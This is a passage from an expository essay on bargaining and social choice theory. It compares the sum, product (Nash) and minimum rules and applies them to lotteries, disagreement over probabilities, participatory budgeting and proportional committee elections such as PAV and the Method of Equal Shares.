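Nakamura studies a compromise that requires independence only when everyone's maximum gain is the same, both before and after the change. With the standard conditions, this leads to a family of rules that score each agreement by a weighted product of people's shares of their maximums, with the product rule at one extreme and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution at the other. He also points out that the criticism of independence doesn't apply if a measure of social welfare already exists. This seems right, because a planner who ranks options by a fixed standard has no reason to change the choice when a lower-ranked option disappears.

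### A defence without independence

The product rule can also be defended without Nash's independence condition. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti agrees with the game theorist Ken Binmore that Nash's conditions are not sensible criteria for fair arbitration, but argues that the rule itself is fair. He imagines an arbitrator who believes that one person's gain really can be larger than another's, but who cannot measure the two on a common scale. The arbitrator can still try to avoid the clear mistake of choosing an agreement when another would give more both to whoever gains more and to whoever gains less.

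The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can make this mistake. It chooses (4, 4) in the capped case. Suppose that on the true common scale, all of Ana's numbers should be multiplied by 0.7. She then gains 2.8 and Ben gains 4. The product rule's choice would have given Ana 4.2 and Ben 3, making the larger gain 4.2 instead of 4 and the smaller gain 3 instead of 2.8.

The product rule can't make this mistake on any scale. Swapping two people's gains doesn't change their product, so an agreement that was better in this sense would have a larger product, and the rule would have chosen it. Mariotti proves that every other rule that meets the scale condition makes the mistake in some case. His result also holds for a short list of options without lotteries, whereas Nash's proof relies on convexity. But the result concerns gains over the disagreement point, not how well off people are, so it doesn't answer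 the objection that the disagreement point is unfair.

### From a bargain to a ranking of options

A bargaining solution picks one agreement. Kenjiro Nakamura and Mamoru Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, turned Nash's solution into a way to rank all of a society's options. They assumed that there is an outcome, which they called the origin, that is one of the worst possible for everybody. If o is the origin, the welfare of an option x is

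W(x) = (u₁(x) − u₁(o)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(o)).

They proved that no other social welfare function meets their criteria of rationality.

The origin allows the product rule to avoid Arrow's conclusion. By comparing X and Y with a fixed third outcome, we can tell how strongly a person prefers one to the other, even without a common scale. In our nine-person example, "no decision" can serve as the origin, since everyone likes it least. A member of group B is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a lottery with a 6/16 chance of X and a 10/16 chance of no decision. Their gain from X is therefore 16/6 times their gain from Y, whatever unit we use.

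We can compare X with Y by multiplying these ratios, which are 1/5 for each of the four members of group A, 16/6 for each of the three in group B and 2/3 for each of the two in group C. The result is about 0.013, which is less than 1, so Y ranks above X. Multiplying still involves a judgement about how to weigh people against each other, because it assumes that doubling one person's gain makes up for halving another's, whoever they are and however much they have.

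The table gives the products for all four options, along with the results of three changes:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 1,296 | 16,384 | 1,215,000 | 409,600 |
| Group B's utilities halved | 162 | 2,048 | 151,875 | 51,200 |
| No decision worth 2 to group C | ruled out | 0 | 135,000 | 147,456 |
| No decision worth −10 to everyone | 10.6 billion | 37.1 billion | 35.0 billion | 23.7 billion |

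Y wins easily on the original numbers, and still does if we halve group B's utilities. But Z would win if each member of group C could get 2 without an agreement. Each member's gain would then fall from 3 to 1 under Y and from 5 to 3 under Z, which is a smaller proportional drop. W would leave both members of group C worse off than having no agreement. We have to rule it out explicitly, because their two losses of 1 multiply to a positive number.

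If failing to reach a decision would be a disaster worth −10 to everyone, X wins, as it does under the sum rule. When the zero is very low, everyone's gain is large compared with the differences between the options. Adding one unit then raises each person's gain by nearly the same percentage, so the product rule behaves much like the sum rule. The product rule avoids the dispute about units, but the choice of zero can affect the result just as much.

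### Power, threats and the zero

Suppose Ana and Ben can share £100 if they agree, and each values every pound equally. If both get nothing without an agreement, the product rule gives them £50 each. If Ana has another offer worth £40, the agreement adds £60 to what they could get separately. The rule splits that £60 equally, so Ana gets £70 and Ben gets £30. Suppose instead that Ana has no other offer but can credibly threaten to do £40 of damage to Ben's property if he refuses. The disagreement point is then 0 for Ana and −40 for Ben, and the rule again gives her £70 and him £30.

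Kıbrıs explains that bargaining theory gives two negotiations the same solution if they have the same possible utilities and the same disagreement point, however else they differ. An honest alternative and a threat therefore have the same effect if they produce the same disagreement point. In *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986), the economist John Roemer criticised the use of bargaining theory for questions of justice. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon broadly agreed in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), but thought the conditions in Roemer's theorem required a less extreme focus on welfare alone than Roemer claimed.

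One reply is that Nash was describing what rational bargainers would get, and threats do affect that. Kıbrıs distinguishes this descriptive reading from one in which the rule advises an arbitrator. The descriptive reading also answers the objection that the product rule penalises caution. In his example, a country negotiating to join the European Union bargains over its tariff on imports from the Union, on a scale from 0 to 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If both are risk-neutral, the product rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country becomes risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 1/3. A risk-averse negotiator may well get worse terms, but it is hard to see why a fair arbitrator should impose them.

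Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, which doesn't assume Nash's conditions, lent support to the descriptive reading. In the model, two people take turns proposing how to divide something, and each round of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor δ below 1. Suppose the person proposing can always secure a share x. The other person will accept 1 − x if it is as good as waiting a round and then proposing, which is worth δx. Setting 1 − x = δx gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%, and with δ = 0.99 about 50.3%. Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that as both people become more patient, the outcome approaches the product rule's, even when their utilities are not proportional to their shares. This kind of research is known as the Nash program, and Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, argues that it still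 has important questions to pursue. It strengthens the case that patient, well-informed bargainers would reach the product rule's outcome, but not the case that the outcome is just.

Someone who wants to use the product rule for questions of justice can choose a different zero. Nakamura and Kaneko's origin is bad for everyone, so nobody gains an advantage from being able to walk away. But someone has to decide which terrible outcome to use, and our nine people get Y or X depending on how terrible it is. In a group that people are free to leave, the actual disagreement point is a better choice of zero. If the members of group C can get 2 each on their own, they have no reason to stay for W, which gives them 1. This is a good reason to rule out W, but it doesn't show that they also deserve a move from Y to Z.

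## How do the sum, the product and the minimum differ in their verdicts?

The three rules choose three different options for our nine people. X has the largest sum and Y the largest product. Z has the highest minimum, because nobody gets less than 4 from it, while the worst-off people get 3 from Y and 1 from W or X.

Replacing Y with Z takes a total of 10 from groups A and B (1 from each member of A and 2 from each member of B) and gives only 2 to each of the two members of group C. The minimum rule would still choose Z if Y were worth a million to each member of group B. Harsanyi rejected this absolute priority for the worst-off, and d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) report the same criticism in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*.

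### One formula for all three

All three rules belong to one family. The power mean of a list of positive utilities u₁, …, uₙ is

M_p = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where we choose the number p. The lower p is, the more the result depends on the people with the least.

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, because it contains 1/p, so we take the limit as p approaches 0. Moulin notes that u^p is close to 1 + p·log u when p is near 0, so the average of the powers is about 1 plus p times the average of the logarithms. Raising this to the power 1/p gives, in the limit, the number whose logarithm is that average, which is the nth root of the product. The product and the sum of the logarithms therefore rank options in the same order.

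When p is very negative, the smallest utilities dominate. With p = −5, a utility of 3 contributes 32 times as much to the formula's sum as a utility of 6. As p goes to minus infinity, the power mean approaches the minimum. The table gives the results for our nine people:

| | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (sum) | 3.22 | 6.22 | 4.89 | 4.22 | X |
| p = 0 (product) | 2.22 | 2.94 | 4.74 | 4.20 | Y |
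| p = −5 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 3.91 | 4.13 | Z |
| p → −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Z |

X wins if p is above about 0.63, Y wins if p is between about −3.4 and 0.63, and Z wins if p is below about −3.4. W doesn't win for any value of p. Since Y wins over such a wide range, the group could choose Y without believing that the product is exactly right.

The value of p also sets the rate at which we trade one person's utility for another's. A small gain for someone with utility u counts in proportion to u^(p−1). Under X, a member of group C has utility 2 and a member of group B has utility 16. A small gain for the member of C counts the same as an equal gain for the member of B under the sum rule, 8 times as much under the product rule, and 64 times as much with p = −1.

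Moulin derives this family from a few conditions on how we rank lists of positive utilities. The ranking treats everyone alike and changes without sudden jumps, and a list ranks higher when somebody gains. People who fare equally well under both options don't affect the ranking, so, as in Debreu's result, it must use a sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ) for some increasing function g. If multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number doesn't change the ranking, g can only be a power or a logarithm. The last condition is the Pigou-Dalton principle, that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse if the total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks. This rules out any p above 1. With p = 2, giving one person 10 and another 0 would score 100, while giving them 5 each would score 50.

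At the far end of the family, the rankings approach leximin, a refinement of the minimum rule. Leximin compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. W and X tie under the minimum rule, but leximin ranks X higher because four people get 1 from X and five get 1 from W.

Moulin considers the product a sensible compromise between the sum and the minimum, but on this view any other p below 1 is one too. A better reason to single out the product is that it requires less information than the rules with nearby values of p.

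### What each rule must know

Changing the numbers shows what each rule depends on. If we add 2 to every utility of group C's members, the sum for every option rises by 4, so the sum rule still picks X. The minimum rule switches from Z to Y, because the worst-off people now get 5 from Y and 4 from Z. Rescaling group B's utilities, as we did earlier, can change the sum rule's choice but not the product rule's.

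| Rule | What it must know | Changes that never affect its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A common unit | Adding a different constant to each person's utilities |
| Product | A zero for each person | Multiplying each person's gains by a different positive number |
| Minimum | Comparable levels | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities |
| Any other p below 1 | A common unit and a zero for each person | Multiplying everyone's gains by the same positive number |

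With p = ½, for example, Y beats X on the original numbers, but X wins if we double group B's utilities or add 10 to everyone's.

The information we have also limits the rules we can use. Suppose we can compare people's gains in utility but not their levels. Then, as d'Aspremont shows, any ranking that meets a strong form of the Pareto condition must favour an option with a larger weighted sum. To see why, suppose the ranking treats giving Ana 2 and taking 3 from Ben as neutral. We can shift either person's zero without losing information, so this exchange must be neutral however well off each of them is. We can also change the common unit, so giving Ana 4 and taking 6 from Ben must be neutral too. The ranking therefore trades their utilities at a fixed rate, which is one for one if it treats people alike. David Blackwell and Abe Girshick proved an early result of this kind in 1954. D'Aspremont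 and Louis Gevers brought it into social choice theory in 1977, and Kevin Roberts published a related theorem in 1980.

If each person's utility instead has a meaningful zero but its own unit, society must weigh changes in utility as percentages. If doubling Ana's utility makes up for halving Ben's in one case, it must do so in every case. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Tsui and Weymark, 1997) proves that a continuous ranking of positive utilities that meets the Pareto condition must then use a weighted product, in which each person's utility is raised to a power before multiplying. If the ranking also treats people alike, the powers are equal.

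The theorem holds only if everyone's utility stays above zero. If utilities can also be negative, the same conditions allow only a dictatorship. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simpler proof of this result. The dictatorship result is another reason to exclude, before using the product rule, options that leave somebody below the disagreement point.

Defending the minimum rule requires a principle of fairness that favours the worse-off, as well as comparable utility levels. Comparable levels alone do not lead to the minimum rule, because a rule that considered only the best-off person would use the same kind of information.

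### The weighted sum behind a product

When the set of possible gains is convex, as it is if the group can use lotteries, the option with the largest product also has the largest weighted sum for one particular set of weights. Let g₁*, …, gₙ* be the gains with the largest product. If we move a small fraction t of the way towards some other possible gains g₁, …, gₙ, the sum of the logarithms changes by about

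t × ((g₁ − g₁*)/g₁* + … + (gₙ − gₙ*)/gₙ*).

This can't be positive, or we would have found a larger product. So g₁/g₁* + … + gₙ/gₙ* is never more than n, its value at the product rule's choice. That choice therefore maximises a weighted sum in which each person's weight is one divided by their gain at that choice. In the earlier bargain where u₁ + 2u₂ could not exceed 12, the product rule gave Ana 6 and Ben 3. Their weights are 1/6 and 1/3, and no agreement has a weighted sum above 6/6 + 3/3 = 2.

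This doesn't turn the product rule into a form of the sum rule. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a forum post that defends the sum, points out that every efficient point on a convex frontier maximises some weighted sum. With the product rule, the weights depend on the gains, so we know them only after making the choice, and they change if the available agreements change.

The result can fail when the group has only a short list of options. If Y is the choice, the weight for each of our nine people is 1/5 in group A, 1/6 in group B and 1/3 in group C. X then has a weighted sum of 10.1, compared with 9 for Y. If the group could use lotteries, the product rule would choose one with about an 11% chance of X and an 89% chance of Y, which raises the product from 1.215 million to about 1.29 million. The rule therefore sometimes favors a gamble between two outcomes even when it ranks one clearly above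 the other.

### Tossing a coin for a prize

Suppose Ana and Ben both want a prize that they can't divide. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, so awarding it to either of them gives a product of 0. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of ½, for a product of ¼, so the product rule ranks the toss above either award. The minimum rule does too, if we apply it to expected utilities. The sum rule ranks all three options equally, because each has a sum of 1.

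Diamond used this kind of case to object to Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem relies on an independence condition from expected utility theory, under which replacing an outcome in a lottery with an equally good one doesn't make the lottery better or worse. So if an award to Ana is as good as an award to Ben, a coin toss between them must be exactly as good as either. Diamond accepted this reasoning for one person's choices but not for society's, since society may care about giving both people a fair chance.

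Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences*, shows with an example how the product rule breaks the condition. In our case, the rule gives Ana the prize on heads if Ben gets it when the coin lands tails, but gives it to Ben on heads if Ana gets it on tails. The choice on heads therefore depends on what would have happened on tails. Sprumont defends this by arguing that Ana should get the prize on heads because Ben had his chance on tails, and that this reason disappears if Ana gets the prize on tails too. He proposes a weaker condition, under which changing the tails outcome must not affect the choice on heads if everyone is indifferent to the change.

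Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose on behalf of society should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their private lives. The product rule also has a practical problem. Suppose the coin lands heads and Ana wins. If the group now applies the rule again, giving her the prize has a product of 0 and another toss has a product of ¼, so the group tosses again and never hands over the prize. It can avoid this by treating Ben's lost chance as something he has already received, but then it has to remember past lotteries as well as compare the remaining options.

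We could instead compute the product after the coin lands and average over the two results. The toss then scores 0, like the two awards, which restores the independence condition. But this version violates the Pareto condition. An option that gives Ana and Ben 0.4 each for certain scores 0.16 and beats the toss, although both prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum can satisfy both conditions.

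*Total utilitarianism is fine* argues that lottery-based utilities already include people's attitudes to risk, so a planner who multiplies these utilities adds caution that the people don't have. This is a good objection to the version that chooses 0.4 each, but a weaker reply to Diamond, who was concerned with how society shares out chances, not how much risk it takes.

The coin also stays fair however much the prize means to each person. If it is worth 100 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and Ana gets it with probability q, the product is 100q × (1 − q), which is still largest at q = ½. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) prove a more general result in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, which asks how to act when we don't know which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as bargainers and raise each theory's gain to the power of the probability we give that theory. Suppose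 two theories disagree about two options, and each theory's zero is the option it favours less. The product rule then chooses each option with the probability we give the theory that favours it. If we give one theory a probability of 75%, we have a 75% chance of doing what it recommends, however much is at stake according to the other.

The sum rule would give Ana the prize outright, since 100 is more than 1. If we trust that both utilities are measured in a common unit, giving Ben an equal chance is very wasteful. If we don't, we have no evidence that the prize matters more to Ana, and the coin toss is hard to improve on.

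### Several decisions at once

A group usually has more than one decision to make, and the product rule's results can depend on whether we take the decisions separately or together. Suppose Ana and Ben face two issues and each person's gains from them add up. Ana's gain comes first in each pair:

- Issue 1: (5, 1) or (2, 3).
- Issue 2: (1, 5) or (3, 2).

If they take the issues separately, the products are 5 and 6 on each. The product rule chooses (2, 3) and then (3, 2), so each person ends up with 5. If they decide both issues together, there are four possible packages:

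| Package | Total gains | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) and (1, 5) | (6, 6) | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| (5, 1) and (3, 2) | (8, 3) | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| (2, 3) and (1, 5) | (3, 8) | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| (2, 3) and (3, 2) | (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The product rule now chooses (6, 6), which is better for both people. It meets the Pareto condition each time we apply it, but applying it to one issue at a time can still leave everyone worse off than they need be. The minimum rule has the same problem. The sum rule chooses (6, 6) either way, because the total is the same whether we add across people first or across issues first.

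Keeping a running total doesn't help. After choosing (2, 3) on the first issue, Ana and Ben can reach only (3, 8) or (5, 5), and (5, 5) has the larger product. Using lotteries on each issue helps a little, but the lotteries that maximize the product still give each person only about 5.4. Ana and Ben can get 6 each only if Ben accepts a bad result on the first issue in return for a good one on the second.

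Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this dependence as the problem of small worlds. If moral theories bargain over each decision separately, they miss trades that would benefit all of them. If they bargain over every decision at once, nobody could work out the answer in practice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude in the 2019 paper that bargaining is worse than at least one method that adds up the theories' valuations, weighted by their probabilities, though they don't consider the matter clear-cut. A committee that uses the product rule should put related issues into one package before deciding any of them.

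### When people disagree about probabilities

So far, everyone has agreed on the chances. If people disagree about them, even Harsanyi's case for the sum fails. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a utility of 2, and they can bet on whether it will rain tomorrow. The winner would end up with 2.9 and the loser with 0.9. Ana is 90% sure that it will rain, and Ben is 90% sure that it won't. Each expects 0.9 × 2.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7 from the bet, so both want to make it. But the total is 3.8 whether it rains or not, compared with 4 without the bet. A planner who adds utilities and uses a single probability of rain must therefore reject the bet, whatever that probability is, which violates the Pareto condition. Giving Ana and Ben unequal positive weights doesn't help, because we can adjust the stakes to create the same conflict.

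A planner could add up expected utilities while letting each person use their own probabilities. The bet then scores 5.4 and wins. But this planner would rather give Ana a prize if it rains than if it stays dry, and would rather give Ben an equally valuable prize if it stays dry. No single probability of rain explains both preferences, so the planner violates the usual form of expected utility theory, which Leonard Savage developed for cases where people supply their own probabilities.

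Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved another in 1995. As Sprumont describes Mongin's theorem, if a rule always gives society preferences that fit Savage's theory, and treats two options as equally good whenever everybody does, it must copy one person's preferences for most combinations of individual preferences.

One response is to weaken the Pareto condition. Mongin called agreement like Ana and Ben's "spurious unanimity", since they agree on the bet only because they disagree about the weather. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed requiring society to follow a unanimous preference only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, society would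 give rain a 50% chance and reject the bet. Rejecting it seems right when the disagreement is about the weather, since at least one of the two must be badly wrong.

Sprumont prefers to keep the Pareto condition, because the probabilities that we infer from people's choices may not be pure estimates of what will happen. He cites an example that Savage and Robert Aumann discussed, in which a man's wife is gravely ill. The man may think her death very likely but care little about what he would receive if she died, because he wouldn't enjoy life without her. We would then infer from his choices that he thinks her death improbable, although he isn't mistaken about anything.

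Sprumont's rule sets the utility of each person's worst outcome to 0 and calculates each person's expected utilities using their own probabilities. It then raises each person's expected utility to a power and multiplies the results. The powers may depend on the whole group's beliefs but not on anyone's utilities. Sprumont proves that only rules of this kind meet three conditions: the Pareto condition, continuity, and a requirement that adding new outcomes doesn't change the ranking of existing options, as long as no new outcome is worse for anyone than their original worst.

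He illustrates the last requirement with two patients who have different diseases, A and B. Having no treatment is worth 0 to a patient, a good treatment ½ and an excellent one 1. Relative utilitarianism, which scores everyone from 0 to 1, ranks a good treatment for A alone equal to a good treatment for B alone. If researchers then learn that an excellent treatment for B is impossible, a good one becomes the second patient's best outcome and scores 1, so treating B ranks higher. The product rule's ranking stays the same. In this example that is trivial, because each option leaves one patient with nothing and so has a product of 0 in any case. But it also holds generally, because the product rule's ranking doesn't depend on the unit used for anyone's utility.

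Sprumont shows that the rule is still sensitive to new outcomes at the bottom of the scale. Suppose Ana and Ben are about to toss a coin for their prize when somebody adds the possibility that Ana loses her home. Measured from that outcome, going without the prize is worth 9 to her and winning it is worth 10. With equal powers, giving the prize to Ben scores 9 × 1 = 9, while the toss scores 9.5 × 0.5 = 4.75, so Ben gets it outright. Measuring losses from each person's best outcome avoids this problem, but the corresponding rule ranks giving the prize to one person for certain above tossing a coin, which Sprumont considers unattractive on grounds of fairness.

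His three conditions also don't determine the powers. The powers can differ even if the rule treats people alike, because they could depend on how many people share a belief. A group using this rule would have to decide whether people with popular beliefs should have more influence than people with unusual ones.

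## What changes when a budget, seats or time can be shared?

When a group can't divide a prize, it can toss a coin to give each member a chance of getting it. But budgets, time and seats can often be divided directly. A town can divide a grant between projects, a club its meetings between days of the week, and voters a committee's seats between parties.

Suppose ten people share one budget. Six value only project one and four value only project two, and each person's utility is the fraction of the budget that goes to their project. If project one gets a fraction x, the six each have a utility of x and the four each have 1 − x. The three rules divide the money differently:

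- The sum is 6x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 2x, which is largest at x = 1. Project one gets everything.
- The product is x⁶(1 − x)⁴. The slope of its logarithm is 6/x − 4/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0.6. The projects get 60% and 40%.
- The minimum is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is largest at x = 0.5. The projects get half each.

The product rule gives each project a share of the money equal to its supporters' share of the people, whatever the sizes of the two groups. In this sense it is a form of proportional representation. Nearby rules in the power-mean family are not proportional. Project one would get 69% of the money with p = ½ and 55% with p = −1.

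### What a group could do alone

In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) study participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They measure fairness by the core. A division of the budget is in the core if no group of residents could take a share of the money proportional to its size and spend it in a way that makes every member better off.

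Only the 60–40 split passes this test in our example. If project one gets everything, the four can object that their 40% of the budget would give them 0.4 each instead of nothing. If each project gets half, the six can object that their 60% would give them 0.6 each instead of 0.5.

Letting each person spend a tenth of the budget would also produce the 60–40 split here, but when people partly agree, it can leave everyone worse off than the product rule would. Suppose all ten value a third project at 0.7 times their favourite. If everyone spends their tenth on their favourite, the six get 0.6 and the four get 0.4. The product rule puts the whole budget into the third project, which gives everyone 0.7.

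The product rule's choice is always in the core if utility is proportional to spending. The proof uses an inequality from the previous section. If person i gains gᵢ* under the product rule and gᵢ under any other possible division, the ratios gᵢ/gᵢ* add up to at most n, the number of people. Suppose a group of s people could use its part of the budget, s/n, to give every member more than gᵢ*. Applying the same plan to the whole budget would multiply those gains by n/s. Each member's ratio would then be above n/s, so the group's ratios alone would add up to more than n, which is impossible.

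Fain and colleagues connect this to an older idea in economics, the Lindahl equilibrium. Each person gets an equal part of the budget in imaginary money and faces personal prices, set so that everyone would choose to buy the same division. The prices are only a way to explain the division, and nobody actually pays them. In our example, each of the six would pay a sixth of the cost of project one, so a tenth of the budget would buy the 60% that project one gets. Each of the four would pay a quarter of the cost of project two, so a tenth would buy its 40%.

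### Fair shares

A group may agree on one thing and disagree about the rest. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, consider people who simply like or dislike each outcome. A person's utility is the total share of time, money or probability that goes to outcomes they like. The product rule then offers three guarantees besides the core:

- Each of n people gets a utility of at least 1/n.
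- In a group of s people with identical preferences, everyone gets at least s/n.
- In a group of s people who all like at least one outcome in common, the average utility is at least s/n.

The third guarantee follows from the same inequality. If everything went to the outcome that all members of the group like, each would have a utility of 1. The sum of 1/gᵢ* over the group is therefore at most n, so the average of 1/gᵢ* is at most n/s. The average of positive numbers is at least one divided by the average of their reciprocals, so the group's average utility is at least s/n.

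The minimum rule offers the first guarantee but not the second, because it ignores how many people want each project. If one person wants project two and a thousand want project one, it still splits the money equally. Aziz and colleagues point out that anyone whose preferences match another voter's could abstain without changing the result. Under the product rule, voting always raises a person's utility unless it is already as high as possible. Aziz and colleagues do see a use for the minimum rule when a club must give all its members important training, since nobody should miss out for having an unusual timetable.

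Proportionality reduces total utility. The 60–40 split gives a total of 5.2, compared with 6 if project one gets everything. Aziz and colleagues simulated groups of three to twenty people with random preferences and found that the product rule achieved, on average, between 88% and 98% of the largest possible total, depending on the numbers of people and outcomes. The worst single case was about 70%. Real preferences are not random, so these figures are weak evidence about any particular town. The guarantees also conflict with honest reporting, which the next section discusses.

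### When people put in their own money

So far the budget has come from outside the group. In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) ask how to spend money that people contribute voluntarily. Their example is an Italian scheme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation they choose. In 2017, more than 10 million people took part and the scheme paid out over €300 million. Each person could name only one organisation, though many would presumably have been happy to support several.

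Suppose Ana supports a theatre or a park, Ben supports a library or the same park, and Cleo supports only a swimming pool. Each contributes €100. If each person's money goes to the one project they name, Ana may name the theatre and Ben the library, and each then sees €100 go to a project they support. If both had named the park, €200 would have gone to a project they both support.

The sum rule solves this problem, but it would send all €300 to the park, which has the most supporters, so Cleo would do better to stay out of the scheme. The product rule gives €200 to the park and €100 to the pool. When contributions differ, this rule raises each person's utility to the power of their contribution before multiplying.

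Brandl and colleagues prove that the product rule has these properties:

- It is efficient, in the sense of Nash's Pareto condition.
- We can trace each person's contribution to projects that this person accepts. Ana's and Ben's money goes to the park and Cleo's to the pool.
- If someone contributes another euro, spending on the projects they accept rises by at least a euro.

Two other natural rules are inefficient. One splits each contribution equally between the projects its donor accepts, and the other sends it to whichever of those projects has the most support. Brandl and colleagues know of no rule except the product rule that is efficient and also gives this incentive to contribute for any number of projects, though they haven't proved that there is none. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Richard Stong proved in 2002 that, among rules that add up some function of each person's utility, only the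 product rule, which adds up logarithms, gives every like-minded group its share.

The promise to donors separates acceptable projects from unacceptable ones, but not favourites from other acceptable projects. If Ana much prefers the theatre, her €100 may still go to the park. No efficient rule can promise to spend everyone's money only on their favourites. The rule also doesn't stop people from keeping their money and benefiting from what others pay for. The case for the rule seems strong for the people Brandl and colleagues have in mind, who have already set money aside for charity or would otherwise lose it in tax.

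### Seats on a committee

Seats are harder to divide than money because a candidate can't be partly elected. Suppose ten voters fill five seats using approval ballots. Six approve the five candidates on list P, and four approve the five on list Q. If the seats go to the candidates with the most approvals, list P wins all five.

Proportional approval voting, or PAV, counts a voter's first successful candidate as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓, and so on. A voter who approves j members of the committee contributes

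1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j,

and the committee with the highest total wins.

| Seats for P and Q | Total approvals | PAV score | Product of approved members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 30 | 13.7 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 28 | 16.5 | 4,096 |
| 3 and 2 | 26 | 17.0 | 11,664 |
| 2 and 3 | 24 | 16.3 | 5,184 |

PAV gives three seats to P and two to Q, in proportion to their 6 and 4 supporters. A fourth seat for P would add 6 × ¼ = 1.5 to the score, less than the 4 × ½ = 2 that Q's second seat adds.

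PAV and the product agree here because the sum of the first j weights is about ln j + 0.58 for large j. At j = 10, the sum is 2.93 and the approximation gives 2.88. Adding up voters' PAV scores is therefore nearly the same as adding up logarithms, which is what the product rule does. PAV works better when some voters have no representative, because one such voter makes the whole product zero but only adds zero to the PAV score.

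The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed PAV in 1895, when Sweden was debating electoral reform. Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, describe his dispute with Edvard Phragmén, a Swede who had proposed another rule a year earlier. Both rules divide seats in proportion to support when each voter sticks to one party. They can give different results when voters support some of the same candidates but not others.

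In an example adapted from Phragmén, 4,000 voters fill five seats. Of these voters, 3,000 support one party and 1,000 support another, but all of them also approve candidate A. Suppose A and three candidates from the larger party have been elected, leaving one seat. The smaller party's voters have one representative, A, so a second would add 1,000 × ½ = 500 to the PAV score. The larger party's voters have four, so a fifth would add 3,000 × ⅕ = 600. PAV therefore gives the last seat to the larger party, and the smaller party elects none of its own candidates. Phragmén's rule gives the larger party three of the four seats other than A's and the smaller party one. Phragmén objected that under PAV a small party could never safely join a larger one in backing a shared candidate.

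### Equal satisfaction or equal power?

PAV looks better in another example from Peters and Skowron. Six voters fill twelve seats. The first three voters all approve the same three candidates, plus one candidate each whom nobody else approves. The other three voters each approve three candidates whom nobody else approves. PAV elects the three shared candidates and the nine whom the last three voters approve, so everyone has three representatives. Phragmén's rule gives each half of the electorate six seats, so the first three voters have four representatives each and the last three have two each.

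PAV equalises satisfaction here by giving every voter three representatives, while Phragmén's rule equalises power. PAV's committee is not in the core, because the first three voters could use their half of the seats to elect six candidates who give them four representatives each. Any committee in the core must give some voter four representatives and another voter two, so the core favours groups whose members happen to agree.

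With a divisible budget, the product rule stayed in the core because we could scale up a group's plan to the whole budget. That step fails with seats because the three voters' plan elects three shared candidates, and none of them can be elected twice.

Peters and Skowron prove that changing PAV's weights wouldn't help, because the rule would still be welfarist, meaning that it considers only how many committee members each voter approves. They compare two elections with eight voters and twenty seats. The voters form two halves that approve no candidates in common, so each half should fill ten seats. In the first election, voters agree equally within each half, and filling ten seats per half gives every voter six representatives. In the second, voters in the first half agree with one another more than voters in the other half do, so the same split gives them seven representatives each and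 the others five. Both patterns are possible in both elections. A welfarist rule must rank them the same way each time, so it gets at least one election wrong.

"Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism" proves that no welfarist rule always chooses a committee in the core. Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) comes reasonably close, because no group can use its share of the seats to give every member more than twice as many representatives as PAV gives them. No rule that follows the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people, has a better guarantee.

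In September 2026, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026) settled an open question by proving that every approval election has a committee in the core. The proof avoids the limit on welfarist rules by choosing a committee together with a set of imaginary payments from voters to candidates. It scores the payments by their harmonic entropy, which is highest when voters spread their money evenly. *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends the method to projects with different costs, where it guarantees the core up to one project.

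### The Method of Equal Shares

Peters and Skowron also proposed a rule based on equal power, now known as the Method of Equal Shares. Every voter starts with the same amount of imaginary money and can spend it only on candidates they approve. At each step, we elect the candidate who costs each supporter least, among those whose supporters can still afford them. The supporters split the price equally, except that anyone who has too little left pays all they have. We stop when no remaining candidate is affordable.

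*Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (Baychkov, 2026) gives an example with eleven voters and three seats. Each seat costs 1, so splitting the total equally gives each voter a budget of 3/11, about 0.27. Nine voters approve candidate C, and seven of them also approve D. The other two of the eleven voters approve only E. Two more candidates each have some support among the nine.

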